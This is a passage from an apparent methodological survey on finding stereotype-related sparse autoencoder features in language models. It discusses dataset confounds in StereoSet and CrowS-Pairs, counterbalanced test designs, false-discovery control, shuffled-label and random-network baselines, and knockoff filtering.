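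Even without repeats, the percentages would depend on which collection of texts the passages came from. The rates for GPT-2 Small are two to four times those for the Gemma models. Differences between religions within a model are smaller, although the one for Llama's Hinduism figure comes close. GPT-2 Small's SAEs were trained on a different collection of web text than Gemma's, so the gap between the models may reflect how much crime reporting each collection contains.

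If a feature responds only to the word "mosque", its top passages will mention crime as often as the collection's other passages about mosques. The word search counts a report of an attack on worshippers the same as a claim that worshippers are violent, and it also matches "heart attack" and "radical surgery". To separate the feature's effect from the collection's, a researcher can search random passages that contain "mosque" for the same 12 words. If the rate is the same as in the feature's top passages, the percentage describes how people write about mosques and gives no evidence of a link inside the model.

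Simbeck and Mahran used the same method to link religions with regions and found Islam most prominent in passages about the Middle East. But "mecca" is both one of their terms for Islam and one of their keywords for the Middle East, so a feature that responds only to that word would automatically strengthen the link.

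## Confounds in stereotype datasets and the use of matched pairs

Two sets of sentences can share a template and still differ in something besides the stereotype. A dataset artifact is a feature that separates the two sets through such a difference. Suppose a researcher compares "All women are lazy" with "All women are diligent". "Lazy" is more negative than "diligent" and probably more common, so a feature for criticism or for common words could separate these sentences just as well as a stereotype feature could.

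Writing the second half of a dataset by editing the first creates other differences. If someone changes "an elderly driver" to "an young driver" and leaves the article unchanged, only the edited half contains the mistake, and a feature that responds to grammatical errors can separate the halves. An edit can also change two things at once. "My grandmother can't work a phone" and "My brother can't work a phone" differ in age and gender, so a feature that responds to only one of the sentences could be tracking either difference.

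The usual way to control for confounds is to use a matched pair, two texts that are identical except for the one element under test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both consist of texts that differ in a few words, so they seem to provide ready-made matched pairs.

### Faults in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues audited the fairness benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for pitfalls. They found problems in as many as 94% of StereoSet items and judged only 3% of CrowS-Pairs items admissible, according to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023).

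Those figures are far worse than earlier ones. Crowdworkers recruited by Nangia and colleagues judged 80% of sampled CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of sampled StereoSet items to be valid. The auditors checked for specific pitfalls, which is probably a stricter standard than a crowdworker's overall judgement. An item can express a recognisable stereotype but still be a poor way to test a model for it.

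Some items contain no stereotype. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example of a StereoSet sentence about Norway's very cold climate. Other items test a different stereotype from the one they are filed under. Pikuliak and colleagues reviewed 250 of the gender items and removed 103 that weren't really about gender. Many described a grandmother or a schoolboy, and the crowdworkers had written a stereotype about age. A search for gender features on such items could easily return features for old people.

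*BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version of StereoSet, gives a more detailed count. It manually corrects five of the pitfalls identified in the audit and keeps only sentences on which at least three annotators agreed. The last column of the table gives one feature that each fault might lead a researcher to select by mistake.

| Fault | Sentences affected | Feature it could favour |
|---|---|---|
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | 47 | A topic, such as climate |
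| A stereotype about a broad group is applied to a narrower one | 9 | The broader group |
| The options don't form a stereotype and an anti-stereotype | 15 | Whatever else the options differ in |
| The groups or attributes are unrelated | 58 | A second topic |
| The sentence is awkward | 35 | Unusual wording |

Névéol and colleagues published a revised English CrowS-Pairs in 2022, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) curated both English datasets again before comparing them. It also repeats the audit's criticism that many pairs express the same idea twice with the roles reversed. Even an otherwise clean pair may be unbalanced, because some anti-stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs sound implausible, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out. A feature that responds to implausible text would then be more active on the anti-stereotyped half.

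These faults matter less if they fall on both halves at random, since their effects then tend to average out over hundreds of pairs. If most of them fall on one half, they can make the wrong feature rank first, and adding more pairs of the same kind would only make that result more consistent.

### Swapping the group and the attribute

Pikuliak and colleagues found that even sensible StereoSet items can give misleading results, because each item tests only one group. In the items they used, a model fills a blank in a sentence, and the benchmark counts how often the stereotyped word gets the higher probability. If the model gives "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" for women, the benchmark counts that as bias without checking whether the model does the same for men.

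They checked this by swapping the group in each gender item. RoBERTa-Base, a small model from 2019, preferred the supposedly stereotyped word in 71% of the original items and 64% of the swapped ones. Scores for the two versions correlated at 0.95. In 39% of the items that the benchmark counted as stereotyped, the model's preference was even stronger after the swap.

Word frequency explains part of the model's preference for one word in a pair over the other. Pikuliak and colleagues compared how often the words in each pair occur in a large collection of books. The difference in frequency had a correlation with the model's preference of 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Squaring these values shows that frequency can account for about 17%, 13% and 8% of the variation. Tone is one obvious candidate for the rest.

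CrowS-Pairs has the opposite gap, since it compares two groups on one attribute. Here the researchers changed the attribute, so that a pair calling women and men weak became a pair calling them strong. A model that relied on the stereotype should have changed its preference, but the original and changed scores correlated at 0.52 to 0.89. In one version they negated the stereotype, and the average score fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. That result may reflect the model more than the dataset, because models of this size handle negation badly.

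The proposed remedy is a set of four sentences, such as "Women are weak", "Women are strong", "Men are weak" and "Men are strong". The score subtracts the model's preference in the sentences about men from its preference in the sentences about women:

$$f = \big[\log p(\text{weak} \mid \text{women}) - \log p(\text{strong} \mid \text{women})\big] - \big[\log p(\text{weak} \mid \text{men}) - \log p(\text{strong} \mid \text{men})\big]$$

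This applies the two-by-two test for association features to output probabilities instead of activations. A general preference for "weak" appears in both brackets, so it cancels.

With this score, the model still favoured the stereotype on average in all three English sets, but the items that counted as evidence of bias changed. For gender, the new score and StereoSet's agreed on the direction in only 56% of items, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also wrote 142 four-sentence sets in Slovak about the stereotype that men are more competent than women. Their average score was 0.035 with a margin of error of 0.04, which is compatible with no effect, and they noticed that changing the tense of a sentence often reversed its result.

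Swapping the group named in a sentence is at least as useful for testing SAE features. A feature for common words or for criticism should be about as active on "All men are lazy" as on "All women are lazy". A researcher who selects features using only StereoSet's own pairs can't make this comparison, because those pairs don't include the sentence about men.

### Bias in the corpus or in the analysis

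Suppose a feature passes the swap test and is clearly more active when a text links women with marriage. The link might come from the model's training text, in which case the model really has learned it, however unfair the text was. Or it might come from the sentences the researcher used to probe the model. This is hard to settle for a large commercial model because outsiders can't read its training text.

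Mahran and Simbeck, who also studied religion and violence, avoided that difficulty in *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) by training a small model from scratch on seven works by Jane Austen, about 740,000 words. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on two of its layers and used 318 hand-curated texts to find features for themes such as gender, class and duty. If this model links marriage with money, the link can't have come from web forums or news reports.

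It could still have come from the 318 texts. The two sources are hard to separate in another version of the paper, which uses 37 novels by ten women writers including Austen. Mahran and Simbeck matched features with eleven concepts and scored each match by average precision, which is high when the texts about a concept are the ones that activate the feature most. The best feature for "male" scored 0.74 and was not combined with a second concept. Few features responded to "female" alone, but many combined it with family, marriage or another theme.

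Mahran and Simbeck speculate that the novels' female viewpoint produced this difference, which would make it a bias of the corpus. But if the probe texts about women mention marriage or family more often than those about men do, "female" features will seem to overlap with those themes whatever the novels contain. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the probe texts, but consider this useful because a researcher can choose concepts to suit the application.

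Two experiments would separate the explanations:

- Keep the model and rewrite the probe texts so that women and men appear equally often with marriage, family and money. A pattern that disappears was an artifact of the analysis.
- Keep the probe texts and retrain the model on novels with the genders exchanged. A pattern that came from the novels should now appear for men.

The second experiment is practical only because the model is so small, but the small size also makes it a weak language model. On average, the Austen model was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 90 equally likely ones. Its sentences sound like Austen but often make no sense, so it may have learned which words occur together without learning much about marriage.

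### One context and two answers

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, by Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, matches its texts much more closely than a comparison of two separate sets of sentences does. It uses questions from MBBQ, a multilingual question-answering test. In one of them, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The context doesn't give the answer, but Llama-3.1-8B chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, and correctly declined to answer only in Turkish. When the context added that the grandson was the one struggling, the model still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

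To find features, the researchers gave the model the same context and question twice, once followed by "grandfather" and once by "grandson", and compared the activations on the answer. They used four collections of SAEs covering three models. In each layer, they examined the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and kept the three features with the largest separation for each social category at each place. This gave 1,741 features for Llama-Scope, a collection trained on English text.

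The design excludes most of the confounds described so far. The model's internal state is identical in both versions until the answer begins, so topic, template, source and grammar can't differ between the versions unless the answer itself changes them. Using "grandson" as the control is also sensible, because comparing "grandfather" with the correct response, "cannot answer", would have found features for people or for refusals.

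The answer word still differs, so a feature for old people can pass as a bias feature. The two words may also differ in frequency or in how many tokens the model splits them into. In this context the grandson is also mentioned first, so a feature that tracks the most recently mentioned person could respond to "grandfather". Alternating the order of mention would fix this problem, but no rearrangement of the context can remove the differences between the words themselves.

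### Stereotype features or identity-word features

Of the 139 described Llama-Scope features, 123 (88%) match their category. This is not strong support for the selection, because we would also expect a high match rate if the contrast had simply found features for the answer words.

The feature families that Tumurchuluun and colleagues list make this more likely. Of the 38 gender features, 34 concern pronouns, group nouns or kinship words. The 37 disability features include 14 for depression, anxiety and mental health and 8 for schizophrenia and psychosis. The age features divide evenly among chronological age, later life and childhood. If the selection had found stereotypes, some descriptions should mention stereotyped traits, such as trouble with technology or a bad memory. The closest of the 16 families is probably "affordability and labour", which has two features.

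The descriptions can't rule out stereotype features either. A feature that is active only when an old person struggles with a phone might get the short description "elderly people", because its top passages would be full of them. Also, only 139 of the 1,741 features (8%) have descriptions. The rest could be different, although there is no particular reason to think they contain the stereotypes.

A simple test would repeat the selection with a question that involves no stereotype, such as "Who was wearing a scarf?", while keeping the context and the two answers the same. If most of the 123 features are selected again, they are features for identity words, and the 88% match reflects the dataset's vocabulary. MBBQ's own control set of first names isn't suitable here, because it removes the identity words along with the stereotype.

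### A counterbalanced pair

A direct test would use counterbalanced pairs of questions, in which each answer is the stereotyped answer to one question and the control for the other. For example, the stereotyped answer to "Who found the phone difficult?" is "grandfather", and the stereotyped answer to "Who found the phone easy?" is "grandson".

For each feature the researcher then computes

$$\big[a(\text{difficult, grandfather}) - a(\text{difficult, grandson})\big] - \big[a(\text{easy, grandfather}) - a(\text{easy, grandson})\big]$$

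where a is the activation on the answer. The values in this table are invented.

| Feature | Difficult, grandfather | Difficult, grandson | Easy, grandfather | Easy, grandson | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Old people struggling with technology | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| An answer the model expected | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

With only the first question, the old-age feature has the largest gap, 3.8. Adding the second question reduces its score to zero.

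A model that holds the stereotype will predict "grandfather" after the first question and "grandson" after the second, so the expected-answer feature, which is active whenever a prediction comes true, will score well. Its activation is a sign that the model holds the stereotype, but the feature doesn't represent anything about age or phones. The question "Who was born first?" would distinguish it from a feature for struggling with technology. "Grandfather" is the expected answer there too, but no stereotype is involved, so only the expected-answer feature should be active.

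BBQ already provides much of the material for this test, because its templates include both a question about who fits the negative description and one about who doesn't. Tumurchuluun and colleagues don't report their selection separately for the two. If they had balanced the questions and used a signed difference, a feature for "grandfather" alone should have scored close to zero. The number of identity words among the selected features suggests that they didn't do both, but it doesn't prove it, because keeping the top three features guarantees a selection even when every score is small.

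### Comparing features with output words

Few of the selected features had published descriptions, so the researchers also compared every feature's direction with the words the model can produce. A model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary and uses it to score that token as the next one. For feature i, the measure is the highest cosine similarity between its direction v_i and any token's vector u_w:

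$$\text{similarity}_i = \max_w \cos(v_i, u_w)$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because there are so many tokens, even a meaningless direction will be somewhat similar to one of them. Tumurchuluun and colleagues therefore generated random directions and set the threshold at the cosine that only 1% of them exceeded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold was 0.078.

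| SAE collection | Model | Features active at once | Selected features above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 of 32,768 | 46.9% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | about 158 of 16,384 | 41.7% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | about 10,827 of 32,768 | 8.8% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | about 26,893 of 32,768 | 0.8% |

In Llama-Scope, about 817 of the 1,741 features exceed the threshold. Random directions would give about 17, so chance can't explain the result. In Qwen-Multi, 0.8% of features exceed the threshold, which is no more than random directions would give.

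The threshold is low in absolute terms. At a cosine of 0.078, only 0.6% of a direction's squared length points towards the token (0.078² ≈ 0.006), so a feature can exceed the threshold without pushing the model strongly towards that token.

A feature's closest token can also be misleading. One of the features chosen for age is closest to the token "OLD", but its description is about computer code. Another, chosen for sexual orientation, is closest to "bi", but its description is about history. Both seem to have been chosen because of how their closest tokens are spelled.

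Random directions are also a weak baseline. Beating them shows that the selected features have some relation to output words, but so do many ordinary SAE features, especially near the end of the model, where its state is about to be converted into a word. In Llama-Scope, the share above the threshold rises from 4.8% at layer 11 to 74.7% at layer 31. A more relevant test for bias would compare the selected features with random features from the same layers of the same SAE, but Tumurchuluun and colleagues do not report one. If 47% of those random features also exceeded the threshold, the result would describe Llama-Scope features in general.

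The measure captures only what a feature promotes, so a feature with high similarity to "grandfather" could represent the word, old men or a stereotype about them.

The researchers caution against crediting the training languages for the low figures in the two multilingual collections, because the collections differ in several ways at once. The figures therefore don't establish that SAEs trained on many languages learn concepts instead of words. The most striking difference is in the third column. About a third of all features are active at once in Llama-Multi, and about 82% in Qwen-Multi, so these SAEs are hardly sparse. When thousands of features add up to one vector, no single feature has to resemble a word or a concept.

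### Ablation on a separate benchmark

The researchers then ablated the selected features one at a time and measured bias on SHADES, the multilingual collection of stereotypes. Testing on a different dataset from the one used for selection protects well against artifacts, because a feature that separated the MBBQ answers through a quirk of their wording should have little effect on SHADES.

The bias score follows CrowS-Pairs, and a negative change means less bias. Each test in the table below pairs one feature with one type of bias.

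| SAE collection | Features ablated | Mean change in bias | Tests in which bias fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 535 | −0.055 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-Scope | 744 | −0.016 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | 702 | −0.0008 | 50.6% |
| Llama-Multi | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% |

Even in Llama-Scope, the average effect is tiny compared with the variation between tests (Cohen's d = −0.071). The reduction was statistically significant in 9.6% of its tests, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Some individual effects were much larger than the average. The most effective single ablation lowered the score by 1.005, and many others raised it.

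The near-zero averages for the multilingual collections don't rule out effects in individual tests. In Qwen-Multi, 11.7% of the tests had a standardised effect of 0.8 or more, which the study counts as large, but the biggest reduction in the score was only 0.123. A small change can have a large standardised effect if it is very consistent. We would expect small changes when a feature is one of nearly 27,000 active at the same time.

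For disability, ablating Llama-Scope features raised measured bias by 0.280 on average, while ablating Gemma-Scope features lowered it by 0.090. The Llama-Scope increase is about five times the size of that collection's overall average effect, which was a decrease. The two multilingual collections showed roughly no average effect. If the selected features represented stereotypes about disabled people that the model uses, ablating them should have reduced bias in both English collections.

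Identity-word features could explain why the direction varies. Without its feature for depression, a model may be less able to identify which group a sentence is about, and the effect on the score then depends on what the rest of the sentence makes likely. The features might also support a counter-stereotype, which is why the researchers didn't assume that ablation would reduce bias. Llama-Scope and Gemma-Scope belong to different models and differ in size and sparsity, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The ablation procedure also adds some uncertainty, because it replaces the model's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error along with the feature.

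No feature in any collection had a consistent effect across social categories. This rules out a general feature for prejudice among those tested, at least by the study's criterion. The result doesn't distinguish features for stereotypes from features for identity words, since a feature for "grandfather" and a feature for old people who struggle with phones should both matter mainly for age.

Changing the dataset has the same limitation. SHADES and MBBQ have different authors and formats, but both must name the groups they are about, so a feature for "women" can affect results on both. A control would keep SHADES's group terms and replace the stereotypes with neutral statements, such as "Women live in cities". If ablating a feature changed the model's scores for these sentences as much as for the stereotypes, the feature's effect would come from the group term.

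## Null baselines and false discoveries among thousands of features

Even perfectly matched texts don't protect a search from chance. An SAE has thousands of features, and a few of them will separate any two sets of sentences by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 16,384 features for a difference between stereotyped and neutral text and accepts those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature has no real connection with the labels. If none of the features has one, the expected number that pass anyway is

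$$16{,}384 \times 0.01 \approx 164$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5% across 16,384 features, a researcher accepts only p-values below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. Searching 26 layers of this size takes 425,984 tests and lowers the threshold to about 0.0000001.

A threshold that strict will also reject weak but real features, so many researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features they select. If 500 features pass at 0.01 and chance alone would produce up to 164, as many as a third of the 500 may be false.

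Neither correction removes a confound. In the invented nurse study, the feature for "she" would pass any threshold, because it really is more active on the stereotyped sentences.

### Why the top of a ranking always looks good

Many studies rank the features and keep the top k, which returns k features even from pure noise. With n texts in each set, the Cohen's d of a feature with no real signal varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). If the values follow a bell curve, the highest of 16,384 will typically be about four standard deviations above zero.

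| Texts in each set | Standard deviation of d | Typical highest d from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.2 |

Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large, but a study with 20 sentences on each side can find an effect that size in noise. Ma and colleagues' reasoning features averaged a d of at least 0.675 with 1,000 texts on each side, which is too high to be due to chance, though individual words can explain many of the features.

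Rare features are a particular problem, and a feature for one stereotype could well be rare. Suppose 2,000 features are each active on exactly four of 400 sentences. By luck alone, about 123 of these features will be active only on sentences in the stereotyped half, so they would seem perfectly specific to stereotypes.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. A feature's score is partly signal and partly random error, and the features at the top of a ranking tend to be ones whose scores were inflated by error. Their scores usually shrink on new texts because that inflation doesn't carry over.

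### Testing on held-out text

To correct for this, a researcher can choose features using one part of the data and measure them on the rest. The second measurement is fair if the researcher fixes the layer, summary and threshold beforehand. It also needs a much milder correction. With 20 selected features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this design to study how SAEs represent categories such as fruit and their members, such as apples and pears. They chose two statistics on 50 categories, froze the analysis, and applied it to categories they had not used. The correlation with their theory's prediction weakened from −0.681 to −0.605 in one layer and from −0.933 to −0.914 in another. Both correlations are still strong, but the values from the new categories are more reliable.

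The choice of held-out data matters as much as the amount. If all 400 sentences share a template, a feature that responds to the template will do equally well on both halves of a random split. A bias study should hold out whole templates, occupations and traits, so that a feature selected on sentences about nurses is also tested on sentences about childminders.

### A shuffled-label test, step by step

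A null baseline is the result of running the same analysis on data that can't contain a real signal. Shuffling the labels creates one without new texts or more model runs. A hypothetical study might compare 100 sentences about women with 100 about men, using an SAE with 16,384 features.

1. Run the model once and store one activation per feature for each sentence.
2. Compute each feature's d between the sentences about women and those about men.
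3. Shuffle the 200 labels, so that 100 random sentences count as "women" and the other 100 as "men". The activations stay as they were.
4. Recompute all 16,384 values of d and write down only the highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 of these maximums.
6. For each real d, count the maximums that are at least as high and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + 999}$$

The results might look like this.

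| Feature | Real d | Maximums at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 | 0 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.72 | 3 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.58 | 290 | 0.291 |

Feature C's p-value of about 0.00002 would be convincing if it were the only feature in the study. But nearly three in ten shuffles produce some feature that scores at least as high. Comparing real scores with the highest score from each shuffle corrects for multiple tests. It also takes much less computing than testing each feature separately at the Bonferroni threshold, which would require more than 300,000 shuffles.

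The shuffle has to follow the study's design. With matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within each pair. Ten sentences that differ by a single word should all get the same label in each shuffle, because they are hardly independent observations.

Feature A has passed a test for distinguishing women from men, but a pronoun feature would pass it too. Testing for an association requires the two-by-two sets of sentences about women, men, caring and logic. The researcher computes the interaction for each set. Each shuffle then swaps "women" and "men" in a random half of the sets, which reverses the sign of their interactions. A group detector has interactions near zero with or without the swaps, so it won't stand out. An association feature has mostly positive interactions, which cancel out when half are reversed, so it stands out from the shuffled results.

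The same idea would improve Simbeck and Mahran's comparison of religions and violence, which used 64 religious terms. Researchers could randomly reassign the terms to five groups of the original sizes and recount the features each group shares with violence. Repeating this would show how often a random group leads by as much as Islam does.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of this test. They replaced the members of each category with members of other categories 500 times, and no random grouping matched either of their two main results. The p-value was 0.002, the lowest that 500 draws can give. A third statistic, which they had not chosen as a main result, had a p-value of 0.108, so not every result passes the test. They point out that their random groups did not match the real ones on everything, including word frequency. The test therefore cannot rule out those differences as an explanation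 for the results.

### SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling the labels shows whether a feature follows them, but not whether the feature depends on anything the language model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights. If features from a random model score the same as features from a trained one, the scores are not evidence of learning.

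They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control in which each occurrence of a word gets a new random embedding

For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a label based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly. It then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activate the feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

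In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. The published examples include high-scoring features that are active on a single word. One, in a random network with trained embeddings, is active on "record" and scores 0.969. Another, in a random network whose embeddings are also random, is active on "Christian". Its top passages include both "Christian leaders" and Hans Christian Andersen, and its automatic label mentions religion.

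A search for religious bias could easily select that feature, although the network has never learned anything about Christianity. It works because every "Christian" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers don't erase the difference between that vector and others. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an activation vector is a mixture of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z says how much of each is present. A random layer W turns it into

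$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the mixture z is the same, so an SAE may still be able to separate its parts. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser, but they do not determine which effect matters more.

This explanation limits what the result shows. The "Christian" feature is a valid word feature. The result concerns average scores, and two SAEs can have the same average even if one has only word features and the other has some features for ideas. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

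They found that difference with another measure. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where p_t is token t's share of the activation in the top passages. A feature for a single word has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both a high entropy and a good label. In the random models entropy stayed lower, and features that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor labels.

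But training a model doesn't guarantee that a particular feature represents an idea. One feature from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on "Black" in "Black America", "The Black Panthers" and the title of the novel *The Black Arrow*. It has a label about the colour and a score of 0.993, and it would look like a strong candidate in a study of race.

Like the token concentration ratio, entropy can't tell a feature for the word "caring" from one that is active on "caring" only after "women". Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, avoid this problem by calculating how much each position in the text influences a feature and taking the entropy of those influences. When they paired context-dependent reasoning features with token-driven ones, the context-dependent feature had the higher value in 73–84% of pairs. A high value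 is not enough to identify an association feature, because a feature for the phrase "women are caring" should also depend on both the group term and the attribute term.

The most useful baseline for a claimed bias feature would be to repeat the whole search on an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the same model. If the search returns features with equally high scores and equally convincing labels, those scores are not evidence of learned stereotypes. The randomised copy can also calibrate the two-by-two test. Its layers still mix information from earlier tokens, so some interactions will differ from zero, and the researcher can measure how large they get without any learning by the model.

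### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. Their three baselines restrict one or the other:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay random, and the encoder learns.
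- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which texts activate a feature stay random, while the thresholds and directions learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The frozen decoder's random directions follow the overall distribution of the model's activations.

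| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The third column matters most for bias studies because it measures contrastive selection. The benchmark uses this method to pick a single feature for a concept, such as a profession or positive sentiment, and classifies texts by that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.5, while selecting from random directions scored 0.692, only 0.029 below the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

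A shuffled-label test wouldn't remove such a match. A random direction can contain some real information about a person's profession, so it will also separate new texts. Shuffled labels show whether a feature separates the texts better than noise does, while a partly random SAE shows whether it separates them better than an arbitrary feature of the same model.

The editing score measures whether changing features can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, while still outputting French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen SAE scored as well as the trained one, and its automatic labels were nearly as accurate (0.88 compared with 0.90).

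Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but some of their results don't support so strong a claim. They made 30 comparisons per measure across two models, three layers and two types of SAE. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of one-feature accuracy and 20 of editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

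The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with a learned direction, one-feature accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. That result supports their argument, but the encoder in this baseline can still learn which texts should activate each feature. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7.

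Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for bias research. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. If real models behave the same way, an SAE is much more likely to recover a feature for "she" than one for a rare stereotype. Real features are correlated in ways that the artificial ones were not, so the percentages may not apply to real models.

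### Tests that trained features have passed

Heap and colleagues mention two other, earlier comparisons in which trained models clearly did better than random ones. In one, automatic interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models. In the other, SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained models than from random ones.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features to find equivalent items in different systems, such as the same theorem in two proof languages. They gave more weight to features active on few items. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. They scored both on how highly the correct match ranked, with 1 meaning that it always came first.

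| Task | Random features | Trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath (proof languages) | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light (proof languages) | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| NELL to DBpedia (knowledge graphs) | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.788 | 0.886 |

The trained features performed best on every task, so an SAE can learn structure that a random dictionary lacks. But the method combines many features, and a good overall match doesn't show that any single feature's label is correct. The advantage also depended on the weighting. Without it, the trained features did worse than the model's ordinary activation vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons.

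A search that doesn't use SAEs also separated trained from random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in the raw dimensions of three language models and repeated the search on versions with random weights. None of the 175 features it checked reached its threshold in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. An unsupervised search of the three random models found one feature, active on an incoherent group of words including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

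These results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the measure. Some common measures don't reliably improve with training. Chanin took repeated snapshots of SAEs as they trained and found that some SAEBench scores went down. A bias study therefore can't rely on a good general score for its SAE. It has to measure the effect it claims, such as an interaction between women and caring, on both its SAE and a random baseline, and compare the results.

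### Fake copies of features

The knockoff method gives each feature a fake copy, called a knockoff, to compete with. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it contains no information about the label that the originals lack. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to SAE features for sentiment.

The researcher trains one classifier on the originals and the copies together. Each feature then gets the score

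$$W_j = \lvert \beta_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde{\beta}_j \rvert$$

where β_j is the classifier's weight on the original and β̃_j is its weight on the copy. If the feature is useless, the original and the copy are equally likely to get the larger weight, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the false discovery rate at q, the method takes the lowest threshold t for which

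$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 most active features and set q to 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded it. For the inequality to hold, at most 11 features can have scored below −0.158.

He concludes that about 25% of the tested features carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The second claim doesn't follow, because the method limits false positives but can miss real features, especially when several contain the same information and the classifier needs only one of them. He also calls the features with the most negative scores misleading, although useless features should have negative scores about half the time.

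The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are false. It also depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar built the copies assuming the activations were normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for SAE features, and used a single seed.

In a bias study, the label could be "stereotyped" or "neutral". A feature that passes would probably carry information about the label that the other features lack. In the invented nurse study, that information could be the presence of the word "she". The method removes only correlations that arise by chance, although Enkhbayar presents it as a way to separate real features from spurious correlations. A confound in the dataset produces a real correlation, so a feature that tracks the confound passes.

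The preselection is another obstacle. Keeping only the 512 most active features discarded more than 98% of the SAE, probably including any feature for a particular stereotype. A researcher could choose candidates another way, for instance by contrastive selection on a separate set of texts, and run the knockoff test on the remaining texts.

### Whether the feature reappears

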